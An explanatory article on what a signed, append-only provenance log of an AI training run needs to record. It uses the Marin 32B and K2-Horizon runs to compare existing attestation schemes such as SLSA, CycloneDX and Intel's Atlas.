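# Which events in a training run a provenance log must record

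## What is a provenance log, and what might someone later ask it to prove?

A provenance log is a signed, append-only record of how a developer trained an AI model. The developer adds entries during training so that a verifier can later check statements about the model. The verifier may be a customer, an auditor, a court, a regulator or someone on the developer's own staff. The word "provenance" comes from software security. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google, 2024) uses it for a document that records what went into a piece of software and how its makers created it.

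Most models come with a model card, a weaker record than a provenance log, in which the publisher describes the model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) points out that readers have to take these cards at face value, since nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one. The cards also tend to be vague about training data and hardware, which copyright plaintiffs and regulators have begun to ask about.

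### Training runs and training state

A training run is the computation that turns a set of starting numbers, called weights, into a finished model. The weights start out either random or copied from an earlier model. At each step, a program reads a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes a main phase, called pre-training, that went through 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 134 million tokens a step, that is about 224,000 steps. Two shorter phases on longer documents followed, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts. The score becomes the reward that training pushes the model to increase.

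To continue a stopped run, engineers need the training state, which consists of the weights, the optimizer's running averages for each weight, the data loader's position in the data, and the state of the random-number generators. The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into adjustments. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, or of the full training state, at a given step. The training data is stored in shards, the files into which engineers split a dataset too large for one file.

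In a provenance log, an event is anything that changes the training state, the procedure acting on it, or who or what controls the run. Examples include lowering the learning rate (which scales each update to the model's weights), replacing one grader with another, returning to last Tuesday's checkpoint, and handing control to an AI agent overnight.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash today, reveal the file next year, and let anyone confirm that it is the same file. A hash published this way is called a commitment because it fixes the content without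 revealing it. If outsiders could guess the content, the developer mixes in a random salt before hashing.

The holder of a private key can use it to add a digital signature to a text. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the text and whether it has changed since. An attestation is a signed statement by a person, service or hardware component about a file, step or machine.

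A large dataset may have a million shards. Its shard manifest, the list of files with a hash for each, is then long, and a developer may not want to hand it over. A Merkle tree condenses the whole list into one hash, the Merkle root. With four shards A, B, C and D, where H stands for hashing and "+" for joining end to end, it looks like this:

```
                root = H(h12 + h34)
               /                   \
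      h12 = H(h1 + h2)       h34 = H(h3 + h4)
       /          \            /          \
  h1 = H(A)   h2 = H(B)   h3 = H(C)   h4 = H(D)
```

Suppose the developer has published the root and wants to prove that C is in the list. It hands over C, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes C to get h3, joins h3 to h4 and hashes again to get h34, joins h12 to h34, hashes once more, and compares the result with the published root. Four shards need two extra hashes and each doubling adds one more, so a million shards need about twenty. The verifier sees nothing of A, B or D except hashes.

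In an append-only log, each new entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the copy inside entry 51, and correcting entry 51 creates the same mismatch in entry 52. A developer who holds every copy can still hide the change by recomputing the chain from entry 50 onwards, so someone outside must receive the latest hash at regular intervals during the run.

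A tamper-evident log shows whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when written. The public logs used in web security have the same limit. Engineers built them after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, in 2011, and they record all the certificates that such companies issue. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, being in the log does not make a certificate any better. Its presence lets the website's owner notice a false certificate and hold the issuer to account. A false entry in a training log would likewise remain there, signed, for an investigator to find.

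Log entries are small, but the files they refer to are often large. Microsoft's base model has 962 billion weights. A full checkpoint stores each weight and its two optimizer averages at four bytes apiece, which comes to about 11.5 terabytes, but its hash takes only 32 bytes. The log holds the hash, the step number, the time and a signature. The checkpoint is part of the retained material, which consists of the large files that log entries point to (shards, checkpoints and recordings of operators' sessions). If the developer deletes a file but keeps its entry, a verifier can no longer inspect the file, but can still recognise a copy if one turns up.

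SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an existing standard for software build provenance. It treats each build, the job that turns source code into a program, as an independent execution. At its strictest level, every build starts in a fresh environment, and anything outside may influence it only through parameters listed in the provenance. A training run that lasts for months fits this model poorly, because it carries its state from one restart to the next and people change it along the way.

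### Six claims

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim ties the model to its hash, so that nobody can swap the file unnoticed. A provenance claim is that someone made the model by following a certain process with certain inputs. A property claim is that the model has some feature, such as a given score on a benchmark. Each claim comes with the identity of whoever makes it. The customer first decides whether to trust that identity, and trusts it less if a claim turns out to be false.

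"A certain process with certain inputs" is too coarse for a run of 224,000 steps. People who dispute how a model came about usually dispute something narrower, and different records bear on different disputes. Six claims cover most of the ground:

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | These weights came out of this run, from this starting point | MAI-Thinking-1 grew out of Microsoft's own base model, which began with random weights |
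| Data inclusion | The run trained on this data | Code supplied 16.4 trillion of the 30 trillion pre-training tokens |
| Data exclusion | The run did not train on this data | Pre-training used no private customer data, apart from opt-ins and data covered by agreements |
| Procedure | The run used this objective and these settings | Nobody skipped a batch or changed the configuration during pre-training |
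| Compute | The run used this much computation, on this hardware | Pre-training ran on 8,192 GB200 chips |
| Authorisation | Whoever changed the run had permission to do so | The engineer who restarted the run on Sunday was on the approved list |

Microsoft AI makes all of these statements except the one about authorisation, which is an invented example, though real cases do occur. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process.

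Everything else a provenance log might need to prove depends on showing that the weights came from the logged run. A perfect record of a clean run is useless to a customer whose copy of the weights came from a different run.

Proving that a run didn't use some data is much harder than proving that it did. To show that a run used shard C, a developer needs a Merkle proof for C and evidence that the loader read it, but to show that a run never used some document, the developer has to account for everything the run read. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to commit to a training set so that the trainer can later prove whether a given item was in it without revealing anything about the other items. Such a proof covers only the contents of the committed set. Showing that the run read that set and nothing else requires a record of what the run read.

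### The MAI-Thinking-1 claim

Microsoft AI says that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is a quick way to acquire the other model's abilities. The company is therefore claiming both that the training data contained no text by another company's model and that no training objective rewarded imitating such a model. Its launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, argues that developers who cannot account for what shaped a model cannot fully understand its behaviour or credibly improve it.

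Before asking for records, a verifier would have to pin down the word "distillation", because other models had a hand in the work at several points:

- Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family helped to choose the pre-training data. One found documents with near-identical meaning so that engineers could thin them out, and the other scored web pages about code for quality. They affected what MAI-Thinking-1 read and wrote none of it.
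- Microsoft used a detector and manual inspection to remove AI-written pages from its web crawl. Detectors miss things, so some text by rival chatbots very likely stayed in.
- In reinforcement learning, language models wrote synthetic tasks, rewrote unclear problem statements and judged answers. Microsoft does not name these models.
- The company did distil, repeatedly, from its own models. It trained fresh copies on reasoning that earlier versions had produced, and it merged three specialist models into one by the same method.

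If distillation means deliberately imitating another company's model, none of this contradicts the claim. A stricter reader might also count training against judges as distillation, since a judge's preferences reach the weights through the reward. Whether the claim holds would then depend on who made the judges.

A manifest of hashes would not go far by itself in supporting this claim, because a shard of textbook pages and a shard of chatbot answers both appear in it as 32 bytes. The log would also need the source of each shard and, for every piece of machine-written training text, the identity of the model that wrote it. An entry that only read "distillation" would be useless here because it wouldn't identify the teacher model. For the stricter reading of the claim, the log would also need the identity of each grader. It would also need evidence that the loader read nothing outside the manifest.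 A verifier could then check the list of models for any that belonged to another company.

Even then, a log of the training cluster can't show how vendors produced their data. Microsoft bought problems and preference ratings from vendors, and if a vendor's contractor pasted answers from a chatbot, it happened elsewhere, before the data arrived. The best available record is an attestation from the vendor. For now outsiders have the company's word, which is worth something because a large firm has a reputation to lose. They have little to check it against, because Microsoft AI withholds the full list of datasets and providers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons.

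### When is a record needed?

Logging and keeping everything is impractical, and much of it is secret, so we need a way to tell which records matter. A simple test is to leave a record out and try to describe two histories of the run that would produce the same log, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. If two such histories exist, the log cannot settle the claim without that record or a substitute for it. In symbols, let L(h) be the log that a history h produces, and C(h) the truth or falsity of the claim in that history. The log settles the claim only if L(h) = L(h′) always implies C(h) = C(h′). The test assumes the entries are accurate and checks only whether they are sufficient.

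For example, a developer runs 1,000 training steps on the four shards from the diagram. Shard D contains answers from another company's chatbot. The configuration file schedules A, B and C for the first 600 steps and adds D from step 601. The developer later claims that the run never trained on D. The log has four entries: the hash of the starting checkpoint, the hash of the configuration file, the Merkle root of the four shards, and the hash of the final weights.

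In one history, a company lawyer objects at step 600, an engineer types a command that drops D, and the run finishes on the other three shards. In the other, nobody objects and the run reads D as planned. The first three log entries are identical in both. The final weights differ, and so do their hashes, but a hash looks like a string of random digits. A verifier who cannot repeat the training cannot tell which hash belongs to which history, and so cannot use the log to settle the claim.

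Suppose the developer adds an entry every 100 steps that lists the shards the loader has just read. The last four of these entries include D in one history and omit it in the other, so the record is needed. It must also be complete. If the entry for steps 601 to 700 is missing, the log again allows a history in which the run read D during those steps and then stopped reading it. A log of chip temperatures would not help this verifier tell the histories apart, so the developer can leave it out for this claim.

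Whether the log needs shard entries can depend on the verifier's resources. Microsoft AI reports that its pre-training is reproducible to the last bit, given the same hardware layout, configuration and software. If the small run had that property, and the developer had kept the starting checkpoint and the shards, a verifier with enough chips could train both versions and see which one produced the logged hash. The shard entries would then be unnecessary but still valuable, since reading ten log entries takes almost no compute and repeating a run can take as much as the original did.

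What the log must record also depends on the claim someone wants to prove. The shard entries show that D was dropped after step 600, but not who dropped it. An engineer acting on the lawyer's advice and an intruder with a stolen password would leave the same ten entries, so proving that the change was authorised requires another record of who typed the command and who had allowed it.

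## What happens during a real run, and would existing schemes record it?

In the example of the dropped shard, an engineer intervened once in 1,000 steps. Developers of large models intervene much more often, though few publish the details. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, does publish them. In the summer of 2025 it trained Marin 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, entirely in public. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days.

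### The Marin 32B run

The Marin team calls its method the "Tootsie Roll" process. It starts with a recipe that looks good enough, measures a lot, and changes the run as evidence comes in. The table below lists the main events from the team's retrospective. TPUs are Google's AI chips, which come in linked blocks called slices. The gradient is the correction that a program computes from each batch, and clipping shrinks it when it exceeds a limit. A cooldown is a closing phase in which developers lower the learning rate, usually while feeding in better data.

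| Step | Event | Kind | Led to the released weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts on four TPU v5p slices, with 8,192 sequences in a batch | Planned | Yes |
| 18,500 | Four slices become three, and the batch size drops to 7,680 | Improvised | Yes |
| 21,010 | The run moves to a TPU v4 slice, and the batch size returns to 8,192 | Improvised | Yes |
| About 56,400 | The team tightens gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.2 | Improvised | Yes |
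| 72,233 | The team starts to clip the optimizer's updates as well | Improvised | Yes |
| 80,000 | Two rescue attempts, one with a rebuilt optimizer state and one with a different optimizer | Improvised | No |
| 80,000 | A new architecture starts from the old weights | Improvised | Yes |
| 160,000 | First cooldown ("Bison") runs to step 192,000 | Planned, then spoiled by accidents | No |
| 160,000 | Second cooldown ("Mantis") starts again from the same checkpoint, with a new shuffle and different maths data | Improvised | Yes |
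| About 174,000 | The team adds a dataset of Python code | Improvised | Yes |
| 192,000 | The second cooldown ends | Planned | Yes |

The early changes had external causes. Google could reclaim the first slices at any time, and spare capacity was running out. The team cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 because 8,192 does not divide evenly among three slices.

Most of the later changes were attempts to stop loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Gradient size was normally about 0.2, and larger gradients often came just before a spike, so the team lowered the limit on gradient size to 0.2. It then capped any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and added a setting that skipped such updates. Despite these changes, the spikes had become unavoidable by step 80,000.

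The two rescue attempts lasted a few thousand steps each and failed. The team then switched to an architecture with QK-Norm, which rescales two of the quantities that a model's attention layers compare, and started it from the old weights. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), and stopped spiking. The released model had trained on about 6.44 trillion tokens in all.

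How an event could get into a log depends on whether it was planned, improvised or accidental. Planned events are in the configuration file from the start, although the file may turn out to be wrong. Marin's first configuration scheduled the learning rate to fall over the last 40% of steps, but it actually fell over the last sixth. An improvised event leaves a record only if a person or program writes one at the time. Accidents are harder to record because nobody knows they are happening. Marin's team switched update clipping off by mistake for several thousand steps, and an outdated cached file put benchmark questions into the first cooldown. Only an automatic record of what the machines were actually running and reading would have caught either at the time.

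Even a candid history written after a run dates some changes more precisely than others. The retrospective gives an exact step for the start of update clipping, approximate steps for the tighter gradient limit and the Python data, and no step for the setting that skipped bad updates. The Marin team wrote its account of an earlier 8-billion-weight model after the run, and warns that it may contain minor inaccuracies. That run had five phases, none of them planned in advance.

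### A larger run with many more restarts

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a bigger run in more detail. The largest of its six models has 375 billion weights and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The developers treat automatic restarts as routine and reserve the word "intervention" for deliberate human changes to configuration, data or code. They made a large intervention after 210,000 steps, when they changed the data mix, discarded the optimizer state and reset the step counter to one.

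The routine restarts also changed the run. Every 30 minutes a program checked the recent losses. If they had stayed high for ten steps, with at least one large jump, the program returned the run to the last checkpoint before the losses rose. The run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, but on 40 occasions it went back more than 250 steps, once by 4,217.

The sequence of restarts can get complicated, as it did near step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps, and the run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later it ran into trouble again and restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, until a somewhat deeper rollback got it through. The developers had deliberately set no limit on such loops so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention.

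These restarts don't fit neatly into the three kinds of event. Engineers planned the rule, but nobody planned when the program would apply it, and often no human was involved. The program therefore has to write the log entry itself.

A step number is also a poor address for an event. Marin's steps from 160,000 to 192,000 happened twice, with different data. In the K2-Horizon run, some steps happened dozens of times, and the reset counter gave two different parts of pre-training the same numbers. An entry needs an identifier for the particular launch of the training program, plus the hash of the checkpoint from which that launch started. With those two items a verifier can rebuild the run as a tree. Marin's looks like this:

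```
0 -------- 80,000 -------- 160,000 -------- 192,000   released model
             |                |
             |                +------------ 192,000   first cooldown, abandoned
             |
             +---- rebuilt optimizer state            discarded
             +---- different optimizer                discarded
```

Without such entries, developers have to reconstruct the tree afterwards. *K2-V2* (2025) did this for its analysis, identifying the chain of checkpoints that led to the final weights and examining the abandoned branches separately.

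### Why abandoned branches can still matter

A log should also cover the branches that did not lead to the released weights. Nothing on those branches directly changed the weights, but some claims depend on knowing which branch was which. Marin's two cooldowns started from the same checkpoint, ran for the same 32,000 steps and used the same number of tokens. Only the first included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. If the team claimed that its cooldown did not use those questions, the claim would be true if the released weights came from the second cooldown and false if someone had uploaded the wrong file. If the log records a hash of each final checkpoint, a reader can check which one matches the released weights.

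Such mix-ups are easy to imagine, because the released weights are often not the last ones. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model whose developers released the checkpoint from step 5,161, although training continued to step 5,184. Earlier in the same project, a fault corrupted the checkpoint at step 3,009, and the developers had to resume from step 2,909.

An abandoned branch can also influence the released model when developers act on its results. Marin's team replaced the maths data in its second cooldown partly because the first had scored poorly on maths. One retry like this is ordinary engineering, and the team reported it openly. But if a developer ran fifty cooldowns and released the one with the best benchmark score, some of that score would be luck. A customer relying on the score would want to know how many cooldowns were run.

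Abandoned branches also use compute. Marin's first cooldown consumed 1.07 trillion tokens, which adds 17% to the 6.44 trillion that went into the released model. Leaving these branches out of the log can also hide instability. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, 184 of the 267 episodes of spiking loss happened on branches that the developers later discarded.

Finally, weights from an abandoned branch can re-enter the run. *K2-Horizon* describes starting the next stage of training from an average of four checkpoints. All four came from the main path, but a developer could just as easily include one from an abandoned branch. The model would then have been trained partly on that branch's data.

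However, most abandoned branches are of little interest to a verifier, who would learn little more from forty failed attempts at the same twenty steps than from one. A sensible compromise is to record a short entry for every launch, with its starting checkpoint, its configuration and the step at which it stopped, without requiring developers to keep the large files from failed attempts. Longer branches such as Marin's first cooldown should have fuller records, because they produce usable models.

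### What the existing schemes record

Several schemes already exist for signing statements about how a model was made. Most produce one document for each finished product.

A provenance record under SLSA version 1.2 has two parts. The first defines the build: its type, the parameters that users set, the parameters that the build platform set, and the files it fetched, which SLSA calls resolved dependencies. The second describes the execution: the platform, one start time, one finish time and any useful by-products. The list of dependencies is unordered, and its completeness is "best effort" even at SLSA's strictest level.

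SLSA also advises against listing every intermediate file as a by-product, and recommends including only those likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. For ordinary software, this excludes nearly all of them, because a developer can usually run the build again. A training checkpoint may have taken weeks to produce on thousands of chips, so by the same criterion many checkpoints would belong in the record.

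Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a list made for language models. Their training claims have six fields:

- **Data lineage:** dataset names, versions or hashes, and the rules for sampling from them.
- **Code lineage:** training scripts, configuration and the exact version of the code.
- **Environment:** software libraries and the container image in which the code ran.
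- **Hyperparameters:** a summary of the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form.
- **Compute:** the type of chip and the versions of its drivers and tools, also hashed.
- **Run metadata:** start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and hashes of the outputs.

The developer signs these claims and ties them to the hash of the model file. A customer's system then checks the claims and admits, blocks or quarantines the model. The paper's scheme is a proposal and has not yet been tested. Its most useful field for a verifier may be the checksum of the training logs, since it commits the developer to a detailed history in about 32 bytes. But the proposal does not specify what those logs must contain, and the checksum helps only if the developer keeps the logs.

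A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. The G7 (2026) published minimum elements for AI versions in May. Redwerk's *AIBOM Fields Explained* counts thirteen elements for each model, including its hash and "training properties", and ten for each dataset, including its hash and provenance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the section on models should also describe how developers produced the weights. A developer could do that with a history of the run or with a single sentence.

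CycloneDX, a widely used format for bills of materials, comes closer to a log. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* includes a field called "formulation" and lists training AI models as one of its uses. The field can hold both the declared process and the observed one, each broken down into workflows, tasks and steps. Marin's whole table would fit there. But the field is optional, so a valid bill of materials can leave it empty.

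Intel's Atlas gathers its evidence while the work is going on. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a program that runs beside the training job and works roughly as follows:

1. It hashes every file that enters the job, such as datasets and starting weights, and checks it against known good values.
2. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or tamper with and that can sign a statement about the software it has loaded.
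3. During training, the program records changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration.
4. When the operation ends, it hashes the outputs and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the trusted environment.
5. The record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back from a finished model to its raw data.
6. The signed record goes into an append-only log built as a Merkle tree.

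A prototype slowed training by less than 8% in tests that fine-tuned two kinds of small model: BERT, a language model from 2018, and a reranker, which sorts search results. Most of the slowdown came from generating the records. These were preliminary tests on small jobs, so they are weak evidence about a run of Marin's size. An 8% slowdown in Marin's run would be equivalent to training on another 500 billion tokens. The slowdown could also be much smaller, since a long run may produce fewer records per hour of computation.

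A more basic limitation is that the prototype's trusted environment covers Intel's general-purpose processors, while nearly all the arithmetic in a large run happens on GPUs or TPUs. The paper lists support for these chips as a difficulty for current hardware.

### How Marin's events would have fared

The next table applies each scheme to Marin's run, generously assuming that the developer fills in every field, writes one record at the end for each of the first three schemes, and runs Atlas on every launch. "Final value" means that the record gives the setting or ingredient at the end of the run, but not when it changed or what came before.

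| Event | SLSA 1.2 | Tan and colleagues | G7 bill of materials | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size cut to 7,680 (18,500) | Lost | Lost | Lost | Captured |
| Move to other TPUs (21,010) | Final value | Final value | Final value | Captured in part |
| Tighter gradient clipping (about 56,400) | Final value | Final value | Final value | Captured |
| Update clipping added (72,233) | Final value | Final value | Final value | Captured |
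| Discarded rescue attempts (80,000) | Lost | Lost | Lost | Captured, off the chain |
| New architecture from old weights (80,000) | Final value | Final value | Final value | Captured |
| First cooldown abandoned (160,000) | Lost | Lost | Lost | Captured, off the chain |
| Python dataset added (about 174,000) | Final value | Final value | Final value | Captured |

The smaller batch size is missing from all three end-of-run records because it was neither the first setting nor the last. A careful developer could record the new architecture better than the table suggests by listing the old model as an ancestor. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* does this in its example of a speech model built on an earlier one.

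Atlas does well here, with two limitations. For the hardware move, it could attest to the host computers but not the TPUs. The log would record the abandoned cooldown, but a verifier tracing the chain back from the released model would not find it, because the links lead from a product to its inputs and the first cooldown was not an input to the second.

A developer could record more of the run with SLSA by treating each stretch as a separate build, with the previous checkpoint among its inputs. SLSA's strictest level more or less requires this, because an engineer who edits the settings at step 56,400 influences the build in a way that its original parameters don't list. The path to Marin's released weights would need at least eight such builds. Their hashes would establish their order, and their records would include all the changes of batch size and clipping. Together, these records would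 be close to a provenance log, but the developer could still leave out abandoned builds without breaking any link between the others. Numbering every launch in a single append-only log would reveal those omissions.

Much of the missing information exists already. Marin's own software recorded hyperparameters, code versions, datasets and results throughout the run, and the K2-Horizon team published its training logs. But as Spoczynski and colleagues point out, ordinary experiment trackers typically hold unauthenticated data, so a verifier has to trust whoever controls the tracker. Signed records exist today, but they usually contain little detail. In an October talk, Sun and Evans (2026), two researchers at Dell, named pipeline history that is not tamper-evident as one of four gaps. Their remedy uses adapters to turn a tracker's events into signed statements. This is probably the easiest way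 to start for a developer who already uses a tracker.

### When is a summary at the end enough?

A summary written at the end of a run takes a few hashes and a signature, doesn't slow training, and reveals little about the developer's methods. It also fully supports an integrity claim, which requires only the signed hash of the finished file. Many attacks on AI supply chains happen after training, and a history of the run adds little protection against them. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines it because of the format and the missing signature, so training details such as the learning rate at step 50,000 don't affect the decision.

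A summary is nearly enough to check some compute claims, such as how much compute went into the released weights. Multiplying Marin's 192,000 steps by the final batch size would overcount the training tokens by about 5 billion, less than 0.1%. A claim about all the compute the project used would also have to include the abandoned cooldown, which this calculation misses.

Claims about training procedure are affected more. Marin used its final architecture for only the last 112,000 of its 192,000 steps, and its final data mix for only the last 18,000. Training a model from scratch on those final settings would be a different experiment.

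Final values are most misleading when a run drops datasets partway through. In Marin's 8-billion-weight run, a web dataset called DCLM Baseline made up 93% of the mix for the first 2.7 trillion tokens. The team later began to run out of it and switched to another, so a summary based on the final settings would have left out the model's original main source of text. In Marin's later 32-billion-weight run, the last mix happened to include every dataset from the earlier phases, so a similar summary would have listed them all.

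A developer could fix these omissions by writing a longer summary that lists every change. However detailed the summary, the developer would still write it after the run, knowing which dataset has led to a lawsuit and which branch looks embarrassing. No earlier commitment would contradict a summary that left them out. If an outsider receives the log's latest hash every day, the developer can still lie, but has to do so when logging that day's events, before knowing which lies will be useful.

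Another reason to record authorisation at the time of a change is that a signature at the end identifies only whoever signed the summary. That might have mattered little for Marin, where one researcher was in charge on most days. But in the K2-Horizon run, a program made some of the decisions and engineers made others, and a final signature can't show who or what made each one. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found the same weakness across the field. The tools mostly covered isolated parts of a model's lifecycle and rarely connected the record of what happened with the people accountable for it.

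## Which changes to configuration and code must be recorded?

While Marin 32B was training, its engineers changed the batch size, the gradient limit and how they clipped updates. Saving the configuration file whenever someone edits it can miss changes like these, because the file holds only the values someone wrote down. The training program takes the rest from defaults in its own code, command-line flags, and environment variables, which are settings stored on the machine where it runs.

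### The resolved configuration

The resolved configuration is the complete list of values in force after the program has combined these sources. It can change even when the file doesn't. For example, if the file doesn't set a gradient limit, the program uses its default of 1.0. If the next version of the program changes that default to 0.5, the run will have a new limit once it restarts with that version.

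One setting can also change another. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon tool in which an AI agent searches for settings that make a training job faster. One flag, `--grad-reduce-in-bf16`, changes how chips send gradients to each other. Less obviously, it also stops the program from adding up gradients in 32-bit precision, which changes the training itself. Before each launch, the tool therefore compares the resolved values, rather than the flags as typed, with those of the original job.

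The log must record every setting, because nobody has a complete list of the ones that matter. Amazon's tool has a list of 182 settings known to alter training, plus some known defects, and in tests it rejected all 29 faulty configurations. However, 19 of the 29 had the same fault. They divided the model unevenly among chips, which loaded the wrong weights into some layers. Those 19 jobs had already run before the developers added the fault to their list. If the log contains every value, a verifier can check old runs for a fault discovered years later.

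Existing configuration hashes may not cover every setting. Marin's *Executor framework* names each output folder after a hash of the configuration, but the hash is only sure to include the values that a programmer has marked as versioned. This is sensible for deciding whether to reuse an earlier result, because many settings don't affect the result. But it would be a weakness in a provenance log, since two runs that differed in an unmarked value could share a hash.

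The training program itself should write the configuration entry, just before the first training step. According to Marin's *Executor API*, configurations can contain placeholders, such as the location of an earlier pipeline step's output, which the software fills in during execution. In one launch mode, this happens on the machine that does the training, so the machine that submitted the job never has the final values.

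After the full list at launch, the log needs only the differences at each later change. A restart often has new file paths and a new run name, which would change the configuration hash even if the training stayed the same. The developer can avoid this by hashing such launch details separately, while keeping any value that might affect training in the main hash.

### What does a commit hash fix, and what does it miss?

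Most developers keep their code in Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project. Each saved version is a commit, and its hash depends on the content of every file in it. A commit hash in the log therefore identifies the exact text of the training scripts, but it doesn't cover everything that runs.

| What changes | New commit hash? | Record that shows the change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the training script and commits the edit | Yes | Commit hash |
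| Someone edits the script on the cluster without committing | No | Hash of the uncommitted differences |
| The machine installs a newer library | Only if the project lists exact versions | Installed versions, or container digest |
| Someone recompiles a kernel | No | Container digest, or hash of the compiled file |
| An administrator updates the chip driver | No | Driver version |
| Someone launches with a different flag | No | Resolved configuration |
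| Someone changes a setting in a running program | No | An entry that the program writes at that moment |

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A container image packages the training code with its libraries and compiled files, and its digest is a hash of the whole package. The digest covers much of the software that the commit does not record, but it does not cover the driver on the host machine or any code the program downloads or compiles after it starts.

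Engineers often fix things by hand, so uncommitted changes are common. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) propose recording every console command, its output and the differences from the last commit, because people forget the commands that set up their environment. They also want others to be able to repeat an experiment from its provenance file alone, but say their software can't yet do this.

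Compiled code should have its own record because replacements that should be equivalent sometimes aren't. Fan and colleagues tested models made of many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. In four of these models, a faster kernel for choosing experts sent tokens to different experts. In GLM-4.5, an open model of this type, splitting the layers into 32 groups halved the strength of the term that spreads work evenly among the experts, though its configured strength would still have looked correct. A verifier who later learns of such a defect needs the software versions to tell which runs it affected.

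A commit can also contain code that had no effect on the data. Before the cooldown that Marin abandoned, the team had corrected its preprocessing script to leave out the file of test questions, but the cluster kept using a copy of the dataset made by the old script. Someone reading the current commit could have concluded that the questions were no longer in the data.

### A log entry for one change

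Marin's team lowered the gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.2 at around step 56,400. An entry for that change could look like this, with everything except the two limits and the approximate step invented:

```
entry            412
previous entry   sha256:91d0...e7
launch           marin-32b-017
step             56,400 (first step with the new value)
time             2025-05-20 14:07:32 UTC
change           max_grad_norm: 1.0 -> 0.2
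config before    sha256:3fa2...19
config after     sha256:b84c...70
commit           5e1d09a, no uncommitted edits
container        sha256:c07f...52
checkpoint       sha256:e6b3...d8 (step 56,400)
actor            engineer-04
approval         reviewer-02
reason           Spikes tend to follow gradients well above 0.2
signature        (made with the training program's key)
```

The two configuration hashes let a verifier test whether the "change" line is complete. The verifier takes the old configuration, confirms its hash, replaces 1.0 with 0.2 and hashes the result. If this hash doesn't match the recorded new hash, something else changed as well. The test works only if the program always writes its values in the same order and format, because "0.2" and "0.20" have different hashes.

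The launch name and checkpoint hash identify the branch of the run where the change took effect, which the step number alone can't do. The actor and approval fields support the authorisation claim. The reason field helps readers understand the run, and it is the only field that a program can't fill in reliably when a human made the decision.

### The clipping lapse

Marin's team started clipping the optimizer's updates at step 72,233. The team accidentally turned clipping off around step 74,000, and it stayed off until about step 80,000. At 33.6 million tokens per step, the model trained on roughly 200 billion tokens without clipping, about 3% of the total.

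It isn't clear how much harm the lapse did. According to the retrospective, it may have contributed to the worse instability during those steps, but in a separate write-up of the spikes, Marin concluded that none of the clipping and skipping measures seemed to make a huge difference. A procedure claim that the run clipped its updates from step 72,233 onwards would be false even if the lapse was harmless.

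The retrospective does not explain how the setting came to be off. If it happened at a restart, a comparison of the old and new resolved configurations would have revealed it before the first unprotected step:

```
change           clip_update_norm: on -> off
approval         none
reason           none
```

A program could have refused to start, or alerted an engineer, because the change had no approval. If someone changed the setting while the program was running, the program would have had to record the change immediately. Hashing the live configuration every few hundred steps is a useful backup and would have limited the lapse to a few hundred steps instead of 6,000. In either case, the record would have helped only a later investigator unless a program or person checked it at the time.

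Watching the loss is a poor substitute for recording changes. In Fan and colleagues' tests, multiplying the learning rate by ten moved the loss at the first step by only 0.02%, because the program computes that loss before it makes any update. By the fourth step, the losses of repeat runs of one model with identical settings differed by up to 16.5%, so a strict limit would have rejected correct runs. Marin's loss was already spiking before the lapse, which would have made a change even harder to spot.

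### What can a verifier check?

With these entries, a verifier can check many procedure claims by reading the log. A simple example is Microsoft AI's claim that nobody changed the configuration of MAI-Thinking-1 during pre-training. The log supports this claim if every launch has the same main configuration hash and no entry records a change. The verifier doesn't need to see the settings themselves. A planned schedule, such as a rule that lowers the learning rate over time, is part of the configuration, so following it doesn't change the hash.

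The verifier has more to read for Marin's run because its settings changed repeatedly. The verifier follows the entries along the branch that led to the released weights and checks that each "config before" matches the previous "config after". A mismatch means an entry is missing.

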